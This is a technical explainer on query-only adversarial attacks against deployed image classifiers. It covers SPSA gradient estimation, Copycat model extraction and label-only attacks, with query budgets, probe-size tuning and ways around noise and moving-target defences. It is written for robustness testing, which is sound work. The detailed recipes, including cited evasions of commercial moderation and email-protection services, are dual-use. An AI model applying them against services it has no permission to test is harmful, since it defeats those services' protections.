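# SPSA and Copycat attacks on a classifier that can only be queried

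## What an attacker can do with queries alone, and what a test must fix first

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Companies often run one as an online service. A customer sends a picture, and the service returns "cat", or a list of classes with a probability for each. The customer never sees the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) or the images it was trained on. A person in that position has query-only access, and the deployed classifier is the target model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rate attacks under these conditions as the most practical kind, because the attacker needs only the interface that every customer uses.

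Two well-known attacks need only queries. SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, uses the service's answers to work out how to change a particular image so that the target model misclassifies it. Copycat uses the answers to train an imitation of the target model, which the attacker can then examine in full. Criminals can use both attacks, and so can testers who want to know whether a defence holds on a service they own or have permission to test.

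### Adversarial examples and the perturbation bound

The end product of either attack is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a number, or the attacker could simply replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write the condition as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ the changed one, D a measure of distance and ε the perturbation bound. For images the usual choice of D is the maximum-change norm, written ℓ∞:

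‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is a single stored value, which in a colour image means one colour channel of one pixel. The attacker may change each value by at most ε.

Image files commonly store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a bound of ε = 8, a pixel at grey level 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a pixel at level 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0. Many programs rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, where the same bound is 8/255, or about 0.031, and a tester who enters 8 instead removes the bound altogether. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) turned SPSA into an attack on classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They set ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 (photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ε = 2 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

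The maximum-change norm limits only how far each value moves, so all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image may shift by ε at once. The Euclidean norm ℓ2 is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, so shifting every value by 0.031 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. An ε therefore means little unless its norm and scale are also stated.

Carlini and colleagues concede that no such bound matches real attackers very well, but they argue that a model that fails within the bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. These changes don't require an optimisation algorithm, and many of them would exceed an ε of 8.

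### Attacks and defences that assume full access

An attacker who has the target model's parameters can compute the gradient of its loss (a numerical measure of its error), which is how fast the loss changes as each pixel value changes. Most standard attacks start from this gradient.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every value in the image by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the ε bound after each one, which makes it a much stronger test. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, by minimising the size of the change plus a term that falls as the model gets closer to the wrong answer.

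Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the model their correct labels. It is one of the few defences that have remained effective, though it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Many other defences have turned out to rely on gradient masking, which means they remove the gradient, shrink it or hide it in noise. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, but the adversarial examples still exist.

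Query attacks matter even to a developer with full access, in large part because of gradient masking. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it, had an accuracy under attack (the share of test images still classified correctly after the attack) of 75% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. When Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA against the whole system, including the cleaning step, it fell to 10%. SPSA uses only outputs, so a missing gradient does not stop it. Testers still use SPSA to check for gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares SPSA with PGD on a range of classifiers, treats SPSA being weaker than PGD as a sign that nothing is masked, and finds masking in one family of models.

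### Two routes from answers to adversarial examples

An attacker without the target model's parameters must get a gradient another way, such as by estimating it from the model's answers. SPSA does this by sending many near-copies of one image and comparing the scores the model returns. These queries are correlated, meaning that they resemble one another and the later ones depend on the answers to the earlier ones.

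The other way is to compute the gradient on a different model. In Copycat, the attacker sends a large pool of unlabelled images to the service, collects the labels it returns (the stolen labels) and trains a substitute model on them. The attacker has full access to the substitute, runs PGD or a similar attack on it, and sends the resulting images to the service. The method depends on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to work on another. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers used a version of this method to evade a commercial email protection system from the security company Proofpoint, by training a shadow model and using what they learned from it against the real one.

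One advantage of estimating the gradient directly is that the attacker measures the service itself, including any defence in front of it. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Space of Black-Box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* that their gradient estimates beat every transfer attack they tried on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Transfer attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Uesato and colleagues describe a denoising defence that kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet against examples transferred from the undefended model, but fell to 0% when they ran PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together.

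That second result is weaker evidence against Copycat than it may seem. The examples came from the classifier without its denoiser, which nobody had fitted to the defended system's answers. A Copycat substitute does learn from those answers, but the tester has to measure whether it learns enough of them.

### Scores, hard labels and the flat objective

What the service returns largely determines which attack is available. A score is a number that the classifier returns for each class, such as a probability. A hard label gives only the winning class. Researchers likewise sort attacks into score-based and decision-based (or hard-label) attacks, with transfer attacks as a third group.

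SPSA needs scores. It tries to lower the margin, the amount by which the correct class leads its nearest rival:

J(x) = z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j

where y is the correct class and each z is a logit, the raw output that the model converts into a probability. J is positive while the model is right and negative once it is wrong. Services tend to return probabilities instead of logits, but this costs the attacker nothing. As Bhagoji and colleagues point out, the logarithm of the probabilities gives back the logits up to a constant, and the constant cancels in a difference: log p_y − log p_j = z_y − z_j. An attacker who wants any wrong answer at all needs only the probabilities of the two likeliest classes, because as long as the model is right the correct class is first and its nearest rival second.

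A service that returns only labels hides the small score changes that can guide an attack. Suppose a service that returns scores gives "cat" a probability of 0.910. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in one direction and gets 0.912, then in the opposite direction and gets 0.908, and the difference shows which direction to follow. A service that returns only labels would return "cat" both times. If the attacker codes the named class as 1 and all others as 0, the margin is 1 for every image the model gets right and −1 for every image it gets wrong, so it jumps between two flat regions. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, describe this as a discontinuous step function, on which methods based on small differences fail because small changes to the input do not change the label.

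When the classifier returns only hard labels, SPSA will almost always estimate a gradient of zero and return the original image. Accuracy under attack then equals ordinary accuracy, which a report could present as perfect robustness. Rounding scores to two decimals can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. In the example above, all three scores would round to 0.91.

Copycat does not have this problem. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) assume a service that takes images and returns class labels, and they train their substitute on those labels alone.

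When the service hides its scores, a tester who also wants a direct attack should add a label-only one. These attacks work at the boundary between two classes, where small changes to an image can change its label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) starts from an image that the target model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original by binary search until it is next to the boundary. It then queries the model with many small random variations of that image, records which ones fall on the wrong side, and averages the results to estimate the gradient's direction. The attack takes a step, searches for the boundary again and repeats, reducing the distance to the original. With 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, about 70% of its adversarial examples were within 8/255 of the original. The older Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match that.

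Cheng and colleagues found another way to recover a slope. They choose a direction from the original image, use binary search to measure how far they must move before the label changes, and search for the direction that minimises this distance. The distance usually varies smoothly with direction, but each measurement takes several queries.

Label-only attacks are slower than score-based ones, but Carlini and colleagues note that a defence is less likely to block them by accident, which seems a good reason to run one even where scores are available. Many researchers also now expect real attackers to use them. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Markov Games*, call them the most compelling threat to deployed systems. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) is one recent attempt to reduce the number of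 queries they need.

### Conditions to fix before the first query

A report that says only "we ran a black-box test" leaves nearly all of the test's conditions unstated. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks that work without seeing inside the image classifier they target, and sorted them by what each attack assumes. They found that papers often compare a new attack with an older one that had less access. When they gave one such older attack the same access as its successor, the claimed improvement disappeared. A test of a defence can mislead in the same way, so the tester should decide six things in advance and write them down.

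1. The output. Does the service return scores for every class, scores for the top few, or a hard label, and to how many decimal places? The middle case is common in practice and poorly studied. Suya and colleagues built an attack for a service that reveals only the winning class and its score, allowed it 100,000 queries, and saw a label-only attack called SignFlip beat it most of the time. Partial scores are therefore no reason to skip the label-only attack.

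2. The perturbation bound, with its norm, its scale and the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, and a targeted one must produce a particular class. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a CIFAR-10 network, 1,000 queries brought the median maximum change down to 0.023 for untargeted attacks, about 6 grey levels, but only to 0.134 for targeted ones, about 34. At ε = 8 the same attack at the same price looks strong or useless depending on the goal.

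3. The query budget, per input and in total. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) makes the budget part of the definition: the attack has n queries for an image, and it fails if they run out before the model errs. "Robust" then always means robust at n queries. In the untargeted test above, the median change fell from 6 grey levels at 1,000 queries to 2 at 5,000 and to little more than 1 at 20,000. This may also explain why published figures for label-only attacks differ so much. Vassilev and colleagues write that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts the need at up to tens of thousands. Both can be right for different bounds and goals.

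4. The attacker's data. SPSA needs nothing beyond the images to be attacked. Copycat needs a large pool, and it matters whether the pool resembles the target model's training data in part, entirely or not at all. A pretrained model counts here too, since it carries over what it learned from somebody else's data.

5. Knowledge of the architecture, the layout of the network. Copycat does not require it. All the same, Correia-Silva and colleagues used one design, VGG-16, for both the target models that they trained and the copies, so those results say little about how much an attacker loses by guessing wrong. A tester should record whether the substitute shares the target's design.

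6. Knowledge of the defence. Query-only access limits what attackers can observe. It does not make them ignorant of how the defence works, and Carlini and colleagues hold that a test should assume they know, even when they cannot see the parameters. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, where the method is public and only a key stays secret. They allow a defender to keep some values secret if those values are easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. Randomness drawn afresh for each query qualifies. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. For a moving target defence, which replaces or alternates the models that answer queries, this would mean an attacker who knows that the models change and how they were made, but not which of them will answer next.

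### Cost per input and cost per target

The query budget is counted per input for SPSA and as a single total for extraction. SPSA's queries give information only about the surroundings of one image, so the attack has to start again for the next. Extraction needs a large number of queries once, to label the attacker's images, and the resulting substitute can then be used for any number of inputs. The attacker can craft each adversarial example offline and then needs one query to deliver it.

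*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) ran SPSA with a batch size of 8,192 for 40 iterations, which comes to 327,680 queries per image, or double that if the batch counts pairs of opposite probes. For Copycat, Correia-Silva and colleagues assembled a pool of about 3.42 million images, with 3,297,259 from ImageNet-based collections and 123,403 from Microsoft's COCO collection. The other rows in the table come from Chen and colleagues, who capped HopSkipJump at 25,000 queries per image, and from Bhagoji and colleagues, who fooled Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service with around 200 queries per image.

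| Attack | Queries for 1 image | For 100 images | For 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA, batch 8,192, 40 iterations | 327,680 | 32.8 million | 327.7 million |
| HopSkipJump at its cap | 25,000 | 2.5 million | 25 million |
| Gradient estimation on Clarifai | about 200 | about 20,000 | about 200,000 |
| Copycat, whole pool labelled | 3.42 million | 3.42 million | 3.42 million |

Copycat takes fewer queries in total than the heavy SPSA run from the eleventh image onwards, but it takes about 17,000 images to match the Clarifai attack. The comparison is rough. The SPSA run was a check on the researchers' own model, where queries use only computing time, while the Clarifai attack used a different estimator, and its published example had the looser bound of ε = 32. *Blacklight* (2020), which proposes a defence against query attacks, gives the usual number of queries for one adversarial example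 as thousands, which is between the two. The saving from Copycat also depends on the examples transferring and on the target model staying the same for long enough that the copy still resembles it.

Rate limits determine how long these queries take. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote. At that rate, the heavy SPSA run would take about three hours for one image and four months for a thousand, whereas labelling the whole Copycat pool would take 32 hours. A claim such as "the defence withstood 10,000 queries" needs to state whether the count is per image or in total. Per image, 10,000 queries is a fair budget for HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, but as a total over 1,000 images it leaves ten for each, which is too few for any of the direct attacks in the table.

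## How SPSA estimates a gradient from correlated queries

SPSA is older than the study of adversarial examples. *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (Spall, 1992) describes it as a way to minimise a function of many variables when one can only measure the function's value, often with noise, and has no formula for its slope. The method changes all the variables at once, in random directions, and estimates the slope from two measurements. Changing one variable at a time would take two measurements per variable.

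In *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, Spall (1998) describes a simulated wastewater plant whose controller had 412 adjustable weights. Changing the weights one at a time took 824 measurements per step, while SPSA took 2. After 80 steps the two methods had reached similar accuracy, but the first had used 65,920 measurements and SPSA had used 160. In an attack on a classifier, each measurement is a query.

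Uesato and colleagues attacked a classifier by using SPSA to minimise the margin J over the pixel values. They built J from logits because logits respond more linearly than probabilities to changes in the image, but log probabilities work just as well.

The logarithm matters most when the model is very confident. *ZOO* (2017), which introduced an attack that estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time, calls it essential because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. Suppose "cat" has a probability of 0.9999 and the runner-up 0.0001, so the margin between their logarithms is 9.2. A change to the image that lowers the margin by 0.1 reduces the probability of "cat" by only about 0.00001, but it raises the runner-up's from 0.0001 to about 0.00011, which increases its logarithm by about 0.1. The service has to return enough decimal places for this to work,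 because the logarithm is undefined if the runner-up's probability is rounded to 0.00.

### One step of the attack

Let x₀ be the original image, x_t the attacker's current version of it, and D the number of values in each. Before starting, the attacker chooses a probe size δ, a number of directions n and a step size α. Each step goes as follows.

1. Draw a direction v, a list of D entries that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
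2. Query the service with x_t + δv and with x_t − δv, and work out J for each.
3. Compute g = v · [J(x_t + δv) − J(x_t − δv)] / (2δ).
4. Do the same for n independent directions and average the results to get ḡ.
5. Move against the estimate, to x′ = x_t − αḡ.
6. Replace x′ with the nearest permitted image, which becomes x_{t+1}.

Spall's formula divides by each entry of v where step 3 multiplies, but the result is the same when the entries are +1 or −1. Spall rules out normally distributed entries because some would be close to zero, and dividing by them would make the estimate extremely large.

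Step 6, as printed in the original paper, picks the permitted image x that minimises ‖x_t′ − x₀‖, but x does not appear in that expression, so the formula cannot determine which image to pick. This looks like a misprint for ‖x_t′ − x‖, the distance from the stepped image to the permitted one. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the step correctly, as a projection onto the region within ε of the source image. Under the maximum-change norm, this only requires clipping. With ε = 8, a pixel that started at grey level 120 and moved to 131 goes back to 128, and any negative value becomes 0.

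Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, clips in the same way. It also replaces the plain update in step 5 with Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of recent gradients and rescales the update for each pixel value. Uesato and colleagues also used Adam, but started from a random point within the bound instead of x₀.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, a and b, and the margin is f = 3a − b. The true gradient, which the attacker doesn't know, is (3, −1), so raising a increases the margin three times as fast as raising b lowers it. The current image is (0.5, 0.5) and δ is 0.01.

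If the attacker draws the direction (1, 1), the two queries are (0.51, 0.51) and (0.49, 0.49), with margins of 1.02 and 0.98. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by 2δ = 0.02 gives 2, and multiplying by the direction gives the estimate (2, 2), which has the wrong sign for b.

With the direction (1, −1), the queries are (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), with margins of 1.04 and 0.96. The difference is 0.08, the quotient is 4 and the estimate is (4, −4). The signs are right, but the b component is four times too large. The other two possible directions, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), swap the two queries of a pair, so they give the same estimates.

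Neither estimate is accurate, but their average is (3, −1), the true gradient. Each pair of queries measures how the margin changes when both pixels move, so the estimate for each pixel includes the other pixel's contribution. That contribution is added for one direction and subtracted for the other, so it cancels in the average.

### Why the average is right, and how large the error is

The same cancellation works for any number of pixels. Write g₁, …, g_D for the entries of the true gradient. When δ is small, the score difference divided by 2δ is close to v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + … + v_D g_D. Multiplying by v_k gives the estimate for coordinate k:

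g_k + Σ_{j≠k} v_j v_k g_j

The first term is the right answer because v_k² = 1. Every other term has the factor v_j v_k, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it averages to zero.

Those other terms are also the error. They are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up, and the expected squared error in coordinate k is the sum of g_j² over all j other than k. That is ‖g‖² − g_k², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Summing over all D coordinates gives (D − 1)‖g‖², and averaging n independent directions divides it by n:

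expected squared error = (D − 1)/n · ‖g‖²

In the two-pixel example, D − 1 is 1 and ‖g‖² is 10, so (D − 1)‖g‖² is 10. The estimates (2, 2) and (4, −4) each differ from the true gradient (3, −1) by 1 in the first pixel and 3 in the second, which gives a squared error of 10.

*Adaptive directional gradients for parameterised quantum circuits* (Coyle, Raj and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent result for quantum circuits, where researchers also have to estimate gradients from measurements. The formula also covers other kinds of random direction. Normally distributed entries raise the factor from D − 1 to D + 1, a negligible difference with thousands of pixel values, and no distribution gives a smaller factor than ±1 entries. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) derives the same (D − 1)‖g‖² as the leading term for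 directions drawn from a sphere.

What an attacker mostly cares about is whether the estimate points the right way. The cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient measures this, with 1 for perfect alignment and 0 for none. The average squared length of ḡ is ‖g‖² plus the expected error, or ‖g‖²(n + D − 1)/n, and the part of ḡ that lies along the true gradient has an average length of ‖g‖. Dividing the second length by the first gives

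cosine ≈ √(n / (n + D − 1))

| Image | Directions (n) | Queries per step | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, D = 3,072 | 128 | 256 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, D = 3,072 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.85 |
| 224-pixel colour image, D = 150,528 | 128 | 256 | 0.03 |
| 224-pixel colour image, D = 150,528 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.23 |

If the estimated gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the true gradient, a short step along it makes a fifth of the progress that a step of the same Euclidean length along the true gradient would make. A setting that works well on CIFAR-10 can therefore be weak on larger photographs, even with the same code.

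Still, a rough estimate is often enough. In *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples*, Hayes (2018) used SPSA to attack 1,000 images of 299 by 299 pixels (268,203 values each), trying to make the model predict the class it had rated least likely. The attack succeeded on every image, with a median of 14,586 queries per image at δ = 0.01. Measuring a single gradient one value at a time would have taken 536,406 queries. Directions with normally distributed or uniform entries worked about as well as those with ±1 entries.

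Errors in the gradient estimate partly cancel across steps as well as within a step, so an attacker can take many steps with few queries each or a few steps with many queries each. Coyle and colleagues prove that for well-behaved losses both approaches need the same total number of measurements, as long as n is much smaller than D. A classifier's margin is not that well behaved, and averaging over more directions per step worked better in their own experiments. When they trained a circuit with 1,770 parameters to classify heartbeats, 25 directions per step gave 76.0% accuracy and a single direction gave 63.8%, for the same number of measurements. Uesato and colleagues also saw faster convergence when they averaged.

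### Why not measure one pixel at a time?

On a CIFAR-10 image, coordinate-by-coordinate differences take 2D = 6,144 queries and give a nearly exact gradient if the scores are exact. SPSA with 8,192 directions takes more than twice as many queries, and its estimate only reaches a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true gradient. Coordinate-by-coordinate differences are therefore the better way to get an accurate gradient when the images are small and the service returns precise, repeatable scores.

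Measuring one coordinate at a time is a slow way to cover the whole image. After 256 queries, the attacker has measured only 128 of the 3,072 slopes. If those were picked at random, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is again about 0.20, but the attack can change only 128 values, although the maximum-change norm allows it to change all of them. Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 ImageNet photographs at ε = 2, with a batch size of 2,048 and up to 300 steps. SPSA reduced accuracy to 2%, while a coordinate-wise version of ZOO, without the shortcuts its inventors used on ImageNet, reduced it to 43%.

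The methods also differ in how far they move the score. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a margin of 5, the margin changes linearly, every pixel value matters equally, and moving each value by ε = 8/255 would just bring the margin to zero. Each entry of the gradient then has a size of about 0.052, and the whole gradient a length of about 2.9. Moving one value up and then down by δ = 0.01 gives two margins that differ by about 0.001. Moving all the values by δ in a random direction and then in the opposite one typically gives a difference of 0.058, which is √D or about 55 times as much. Rounding or a little noise can hide the smaller difference while leaving the larger one measurable. Spall likewise considers SPSA most effective, relative to other methods, when the measurements are noisy.

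### Two senses in which the queries are correlated

SPSA's queries are nearly identical. Any two queries from the same step differ by either 0 or 2δ in each pixel value, and 2δ is about 5 grey levels out of 255 when δ = 0.01. Every query in the attack stays within ε + δ of the original image, so with ε = 8/255 no two differ by more than about 21 grey levels in any pixel value. A service that compares its recent queries would find thousands of almost identical images, which is the pattern that query-history detectors are designed to flag. Copycat's queries don't form such a cluster because they are unrelated photographs.

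Each step's queries also depend on the answers from earlier steps. Within a step, the attacker can draw all n directions in advance and send the pairs in any order, but the next step probes around a new image, x_{t+1}, which depends on the scores from the step before. This gives the defender another way to disrupt the attack, because a wrong answer spoils one measurement and also moves the centre of all the queries that follow. The attacker also has to wait for one step's answers before starting the next, so a slow service slows the attack however many queries it accepts in parallel.

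Correlated queries are a problem for machine learning more generally, because most methods assume that the inputs a model receives in use are independent of each other and come from the same distribution as its training data. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, points out that work on adversarial examples has mostly dealt with attackers who change the distribution, and has neglected those who make the inputs depend on one another. In the simplest attack of the second kind, the attacker submits unaltered test images until the model gets one wrong, then keeps submitting that image. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of 2%, finding a mistake takes 50 attempts on average. If the attacker has 10,000 attempts, the model gets nearly all the remaining 9,950 wrong.

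Adversarial training does not help here, since the attack succeeds if the model makes one mistake and keeps repeating it. Goodfellow suggests a model that changes each time it runs, even after deployment. This is a research proposal, and the defences in the article are deliberately simple illustrations.

Another reason SPSA relies on a fixed model is that it compares the answers to two queries and attributes the difference to the change in the image. This is justified only if the same model produced both answers. A defence that switches models between the two queries of a pair makes the comparison unreliable, while one that replaces its models occasionally leaves most pairs unaffected.

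### Choosing δ when the service rounds images

In theory δ should be small, because the estimate treats the margin as linear between the two probes. Probing on opposite sides removes most of the error from curvature, because the curvature adds the same amount to J(x + δv) and J(x − δv) and cancels in the difference. Spall shows that the remaining bias is proportional to δ². A one-sided version compares x + δv with x itself, which saves almost half the queries but keeps the curvature term. In Hayes's tests, one-sided SPSA succeeded on 9.9% of images at δ = 0.01, 91.6% at 0.001 and 99.9% at 0.0001, while the two-sided attack succeeded every time at all three values.

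One-sided SPSA does best with the smallest of these values, but that value is useless against a real service that takes 8-bit images, because one grey level is about 0.0039 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the current image consists of whole levels and δ is below half a level, both probes round back to the same image. Their scores are then identical, so the estimate is zero and the attack makes no progress.

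Uesato and colleagues used δ = 0.01, which is still the default in torchattacks. For images scaled from 0 to 1, this is 2.55 grey levels. A pixel at level 120 goes to 122.55 and 117.45, which round to 123 and 117, so the actual probe is 3 levels and the attack overestimates the slope by about 18%. This does little harm because it scales every coordinate equally. Rounding the current image before probing and setting δ to a whole number of levels, such as 3/255, avoids the error.

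A black pixel cannot go any darker and a white pixel cannot go any lighter. If a service accepts only valid images, such a pixel moves by δ between the two probes instead of 2δ, and its gradient estimate is half the true value. The torchattacks code clips the image after each step but neither clips nor rounds the probes. This makes no difference on a local network, which accepts a pixel value of −0.01. Image files require valid, rounded pixel values, so an attack that sends them to a service differs slightly from the one in the code.

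Rounding can also undo a finished adversarial example. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran published attack tools and then converted the resulting images back to whole grey levels. The success rate fell from 100% to 53% for NES-PGD, which estimates gradients much as SPSA does but with normally distributed directions, and from 94% to 11% for Bandits, another query attack. A tester should therefore round each finished image before checking whether it fools the model. A misclassified probe shouldn't count as a success, because it can lie up to δ outside the permitted bound.

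The service may also round its scores. In the CIFAR-10 illustration above, a typical pair differs by 0.058 in margin. If "cat" has a probability of 0.97 and the runner-up has the rest, that difference changes the probability of "cat" by about 0.0017. Rounding to two decimals will usually hide this change, but it will be visible with four. A larger δ increases the difference and can make it visible despite the rounding.

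### Noisy and mismatched answers

Noise is the strongest reason for a larger δ. If each score carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, the attack divides that noise by 2δ when it estimates the gradient, so each pair of queries adds an error of typical size σ/(√2 · δ) to every coordinate. According to Coyle and colleagues, the trade-off is that the variance from noise grows as 1/δ², while the bias from curvature grows as δ².

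*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) studies a defence that adds random noise to every incoming image. It finds that the defence's effect depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's probe size. When both were 0.01, the NES attack still almost never failed. An attacker can respond to stronger noise with larger probes, but only up to a point. On ImageNet, raising the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%. *Output Randomization* (2021) reports a similar result for ZOO on MNIST: larger probes helped slightly against noisy outputs but made the attack considerably worse on an undefended network. No single probe size δ is best, so a tester facing a noisy service has to try several.

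Qin and colleagues also consider an attacker who sends each query several times and averages the answers. For SPSA, it makes more sense to use those queries on new directions, which average out the noise at the same rate but also reduce the sampling error and avoid exact duplicates.

A moving target defence can cause a similar error without adding noise. Suppose δ = 0.01, the defence sends x + δv to one model and x − δv to another, and the first model's margin is 0.1 higher on the same image. This difference doesn't depend on v, but the attack divides it by 2δ = 0.02 and multiplies it by v, which adds a false term of 5 or −5 to every coordinate of the gradient estimate. The true entries in the illustration above have a size of 0.052, so the false term is about a hundred times larger.

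The attack still works despite this false term. Even with a single fixed model, sampling error typically puts the estimate from one pair off by 2.9 per coordinate in that illustration. The false term changes sign at random with v, so it averages out over many pairs, as the sampling error does. If every pair is mismatched by 0.1, the cosine falls from 0.85 to 0.63 at 8,192 directions and from 0.20 to 0.10 at 128. The attacker can make up for this by using about four times as many directions. Averaging leaves the mean of the two models' gradients, which suits an attacker who doesn't know which model will answer next.

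However, the number of directions the attacker needs rises with the square of the mismatch. If the margins differ by 1 instead of 0.1, the false term is 50 and the attacker needs about 300 times as many directions. A defence can then survive a test only because the tester made too few queries. Doubling δ halves the false term, provided that curvature does not add too much error at the larger step.

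The attack code can also create mismatches. torchattacks sends all the x + δv probes in a batch to the model in one call and all the x − δv probes in a second. If the defended system picks a model at random once per call, the two probes in each pair may go to different models. Sending both probes in the same call would send them to the same model. Whether a tester may do this depends on how the real service assigns its models, and it isn't possible if the service takes one image per request. Sending the same unchanged image a few dozen times shows how much its margin varies between answers, and so how large a δ the attack is likely to need.

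## Setting SPSA's budget and checking that the attack works

When a model keeps most of its accuracy under SPSA, either the defence is strong or the attack was weak, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. It is easy to run a weak attack by accident because SPSA has half a dozen settings and the code finishes without an error whatever their values. The table compares the settings Uesato and colleagues chose with the defaults in torchattacks.

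| Setting | Uesato and colleagues | torchattacks defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Directions per step | 8,192 | 128 |
| Steps | up to 100 | 1 |
| Learning rate (Adam) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probe size δ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Starting point | random, within the bound | the original image |
| Stops when | the margin falls below −5 | the steps run out |

Each direction takes two evaluations, and Uesato and colleagues allowed up to 1,638,400 evaluations per image, though many of their attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. The library's defaults allow 256 evaluations per image.

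### What "batch size" counts

Uesato and colleagues use "batch size" for the number of directions their algorithm draws, and the algorithm evaluates the model on both sides of each direction. Another report may use "batch size" for the number of evaluations, so the same figure would mean half as many directions. In torchattacks, "nb_sample" sets the number of directions, while "max_batch_size", 64 by default, only limits how much the library evaluates at once. Changing it affects memory use but not the strength of the attack. "SPSA with a batch size of 64" could therefore mean 64 directions, 32 directions, or, if it refers to "max_batch_size", any number. It is safer to report the number of evaluations per image.

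### Steps and learning rate

With Adam, the learning rate is roughly the distance each pixel value moves in one step. This is almost exact on the first step, because Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, leaving little more than the sign. A default torchattacks run stops after one step, so on images scaled from 0 to 1 it moves each value by 0.01, or 2.55 grey levels. If ε is 8/255, that is less than a third of the allowed change.

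In the CIFAR-10 illustration from the previous section, the margin is 5 and reaches zero if every value moves by 8/255 in the right direction. One step of 0.01 along the exact gradient would lower the margin to about 3.4. An SPSA estimate from 128 directions has the right sign for only about 58% of the values, so most of the step's effect cancels out and the margin falls only to about 4.7. The attack fails on this image even though the model has no defence.

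At a minimum, the number of steps times the learning rate should exceed 2ε, so that a value can cross from one edge of its permitted range to the other. For ε = 8/255 and a learning rate of 0.01, the minimum is seven steps. A real run needs more because Adam takes smaller steps when successive gradient estimates disagree.

The learning rate can also be too large. At ε = 2/255, or about 0.008, a single step of 0.01 moves a pixel past the bound, and clipping brings it back to the edge. If the gradient estimates are noisy, later steps may push pixels back and forth without settling. A smaller learning rate is worth trying when the bound is tight and few directions are sampled.

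The tester should also set ε explicitly. The torchattacks documentation gives the default as 8/255, but the code uses 0.3, about 76 grey levels. This makes no difference in a one-step run, but over 100 steps an ε of 0.3 would let the attack change an image almost beyond recognition, and the defence would look far weaker than it is.

### Starting point, probe size and stopping rule

A random start helps when the model's score is unusually flat right at the original image, as can happen after adversarial training with single-step attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked an MNIST network of this kind in a single step, estimating the gradient one pixel at a time. They succeeded on 2.8% of images when they started from the original and on 32.2% when they first added a small random change. Their multi-step version succeeded on 76.5%, so the starting point probably matters less when the attack takes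 many steps.

The probe size has to suit the interface as well as the model. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) used δ = 0.001 with SPSA on local CIFAR-10 models. That is about a quarter of a grey level, which is too small for a service that accepts only 8-bit images.

Dong and colleagues stopped each attack at the first misclassification, which saves queries and is sound when the model always gives the same answer to the same image. Uesato and colleagues used a stricter rule, with a margin of −5, at which the model rates a wrong class about 150 times as likely as the correct one. A defence that adds noise or switches models can misclassify an image once by chance, so an attack on it needs a margin like this or repeated queries on the finished image.

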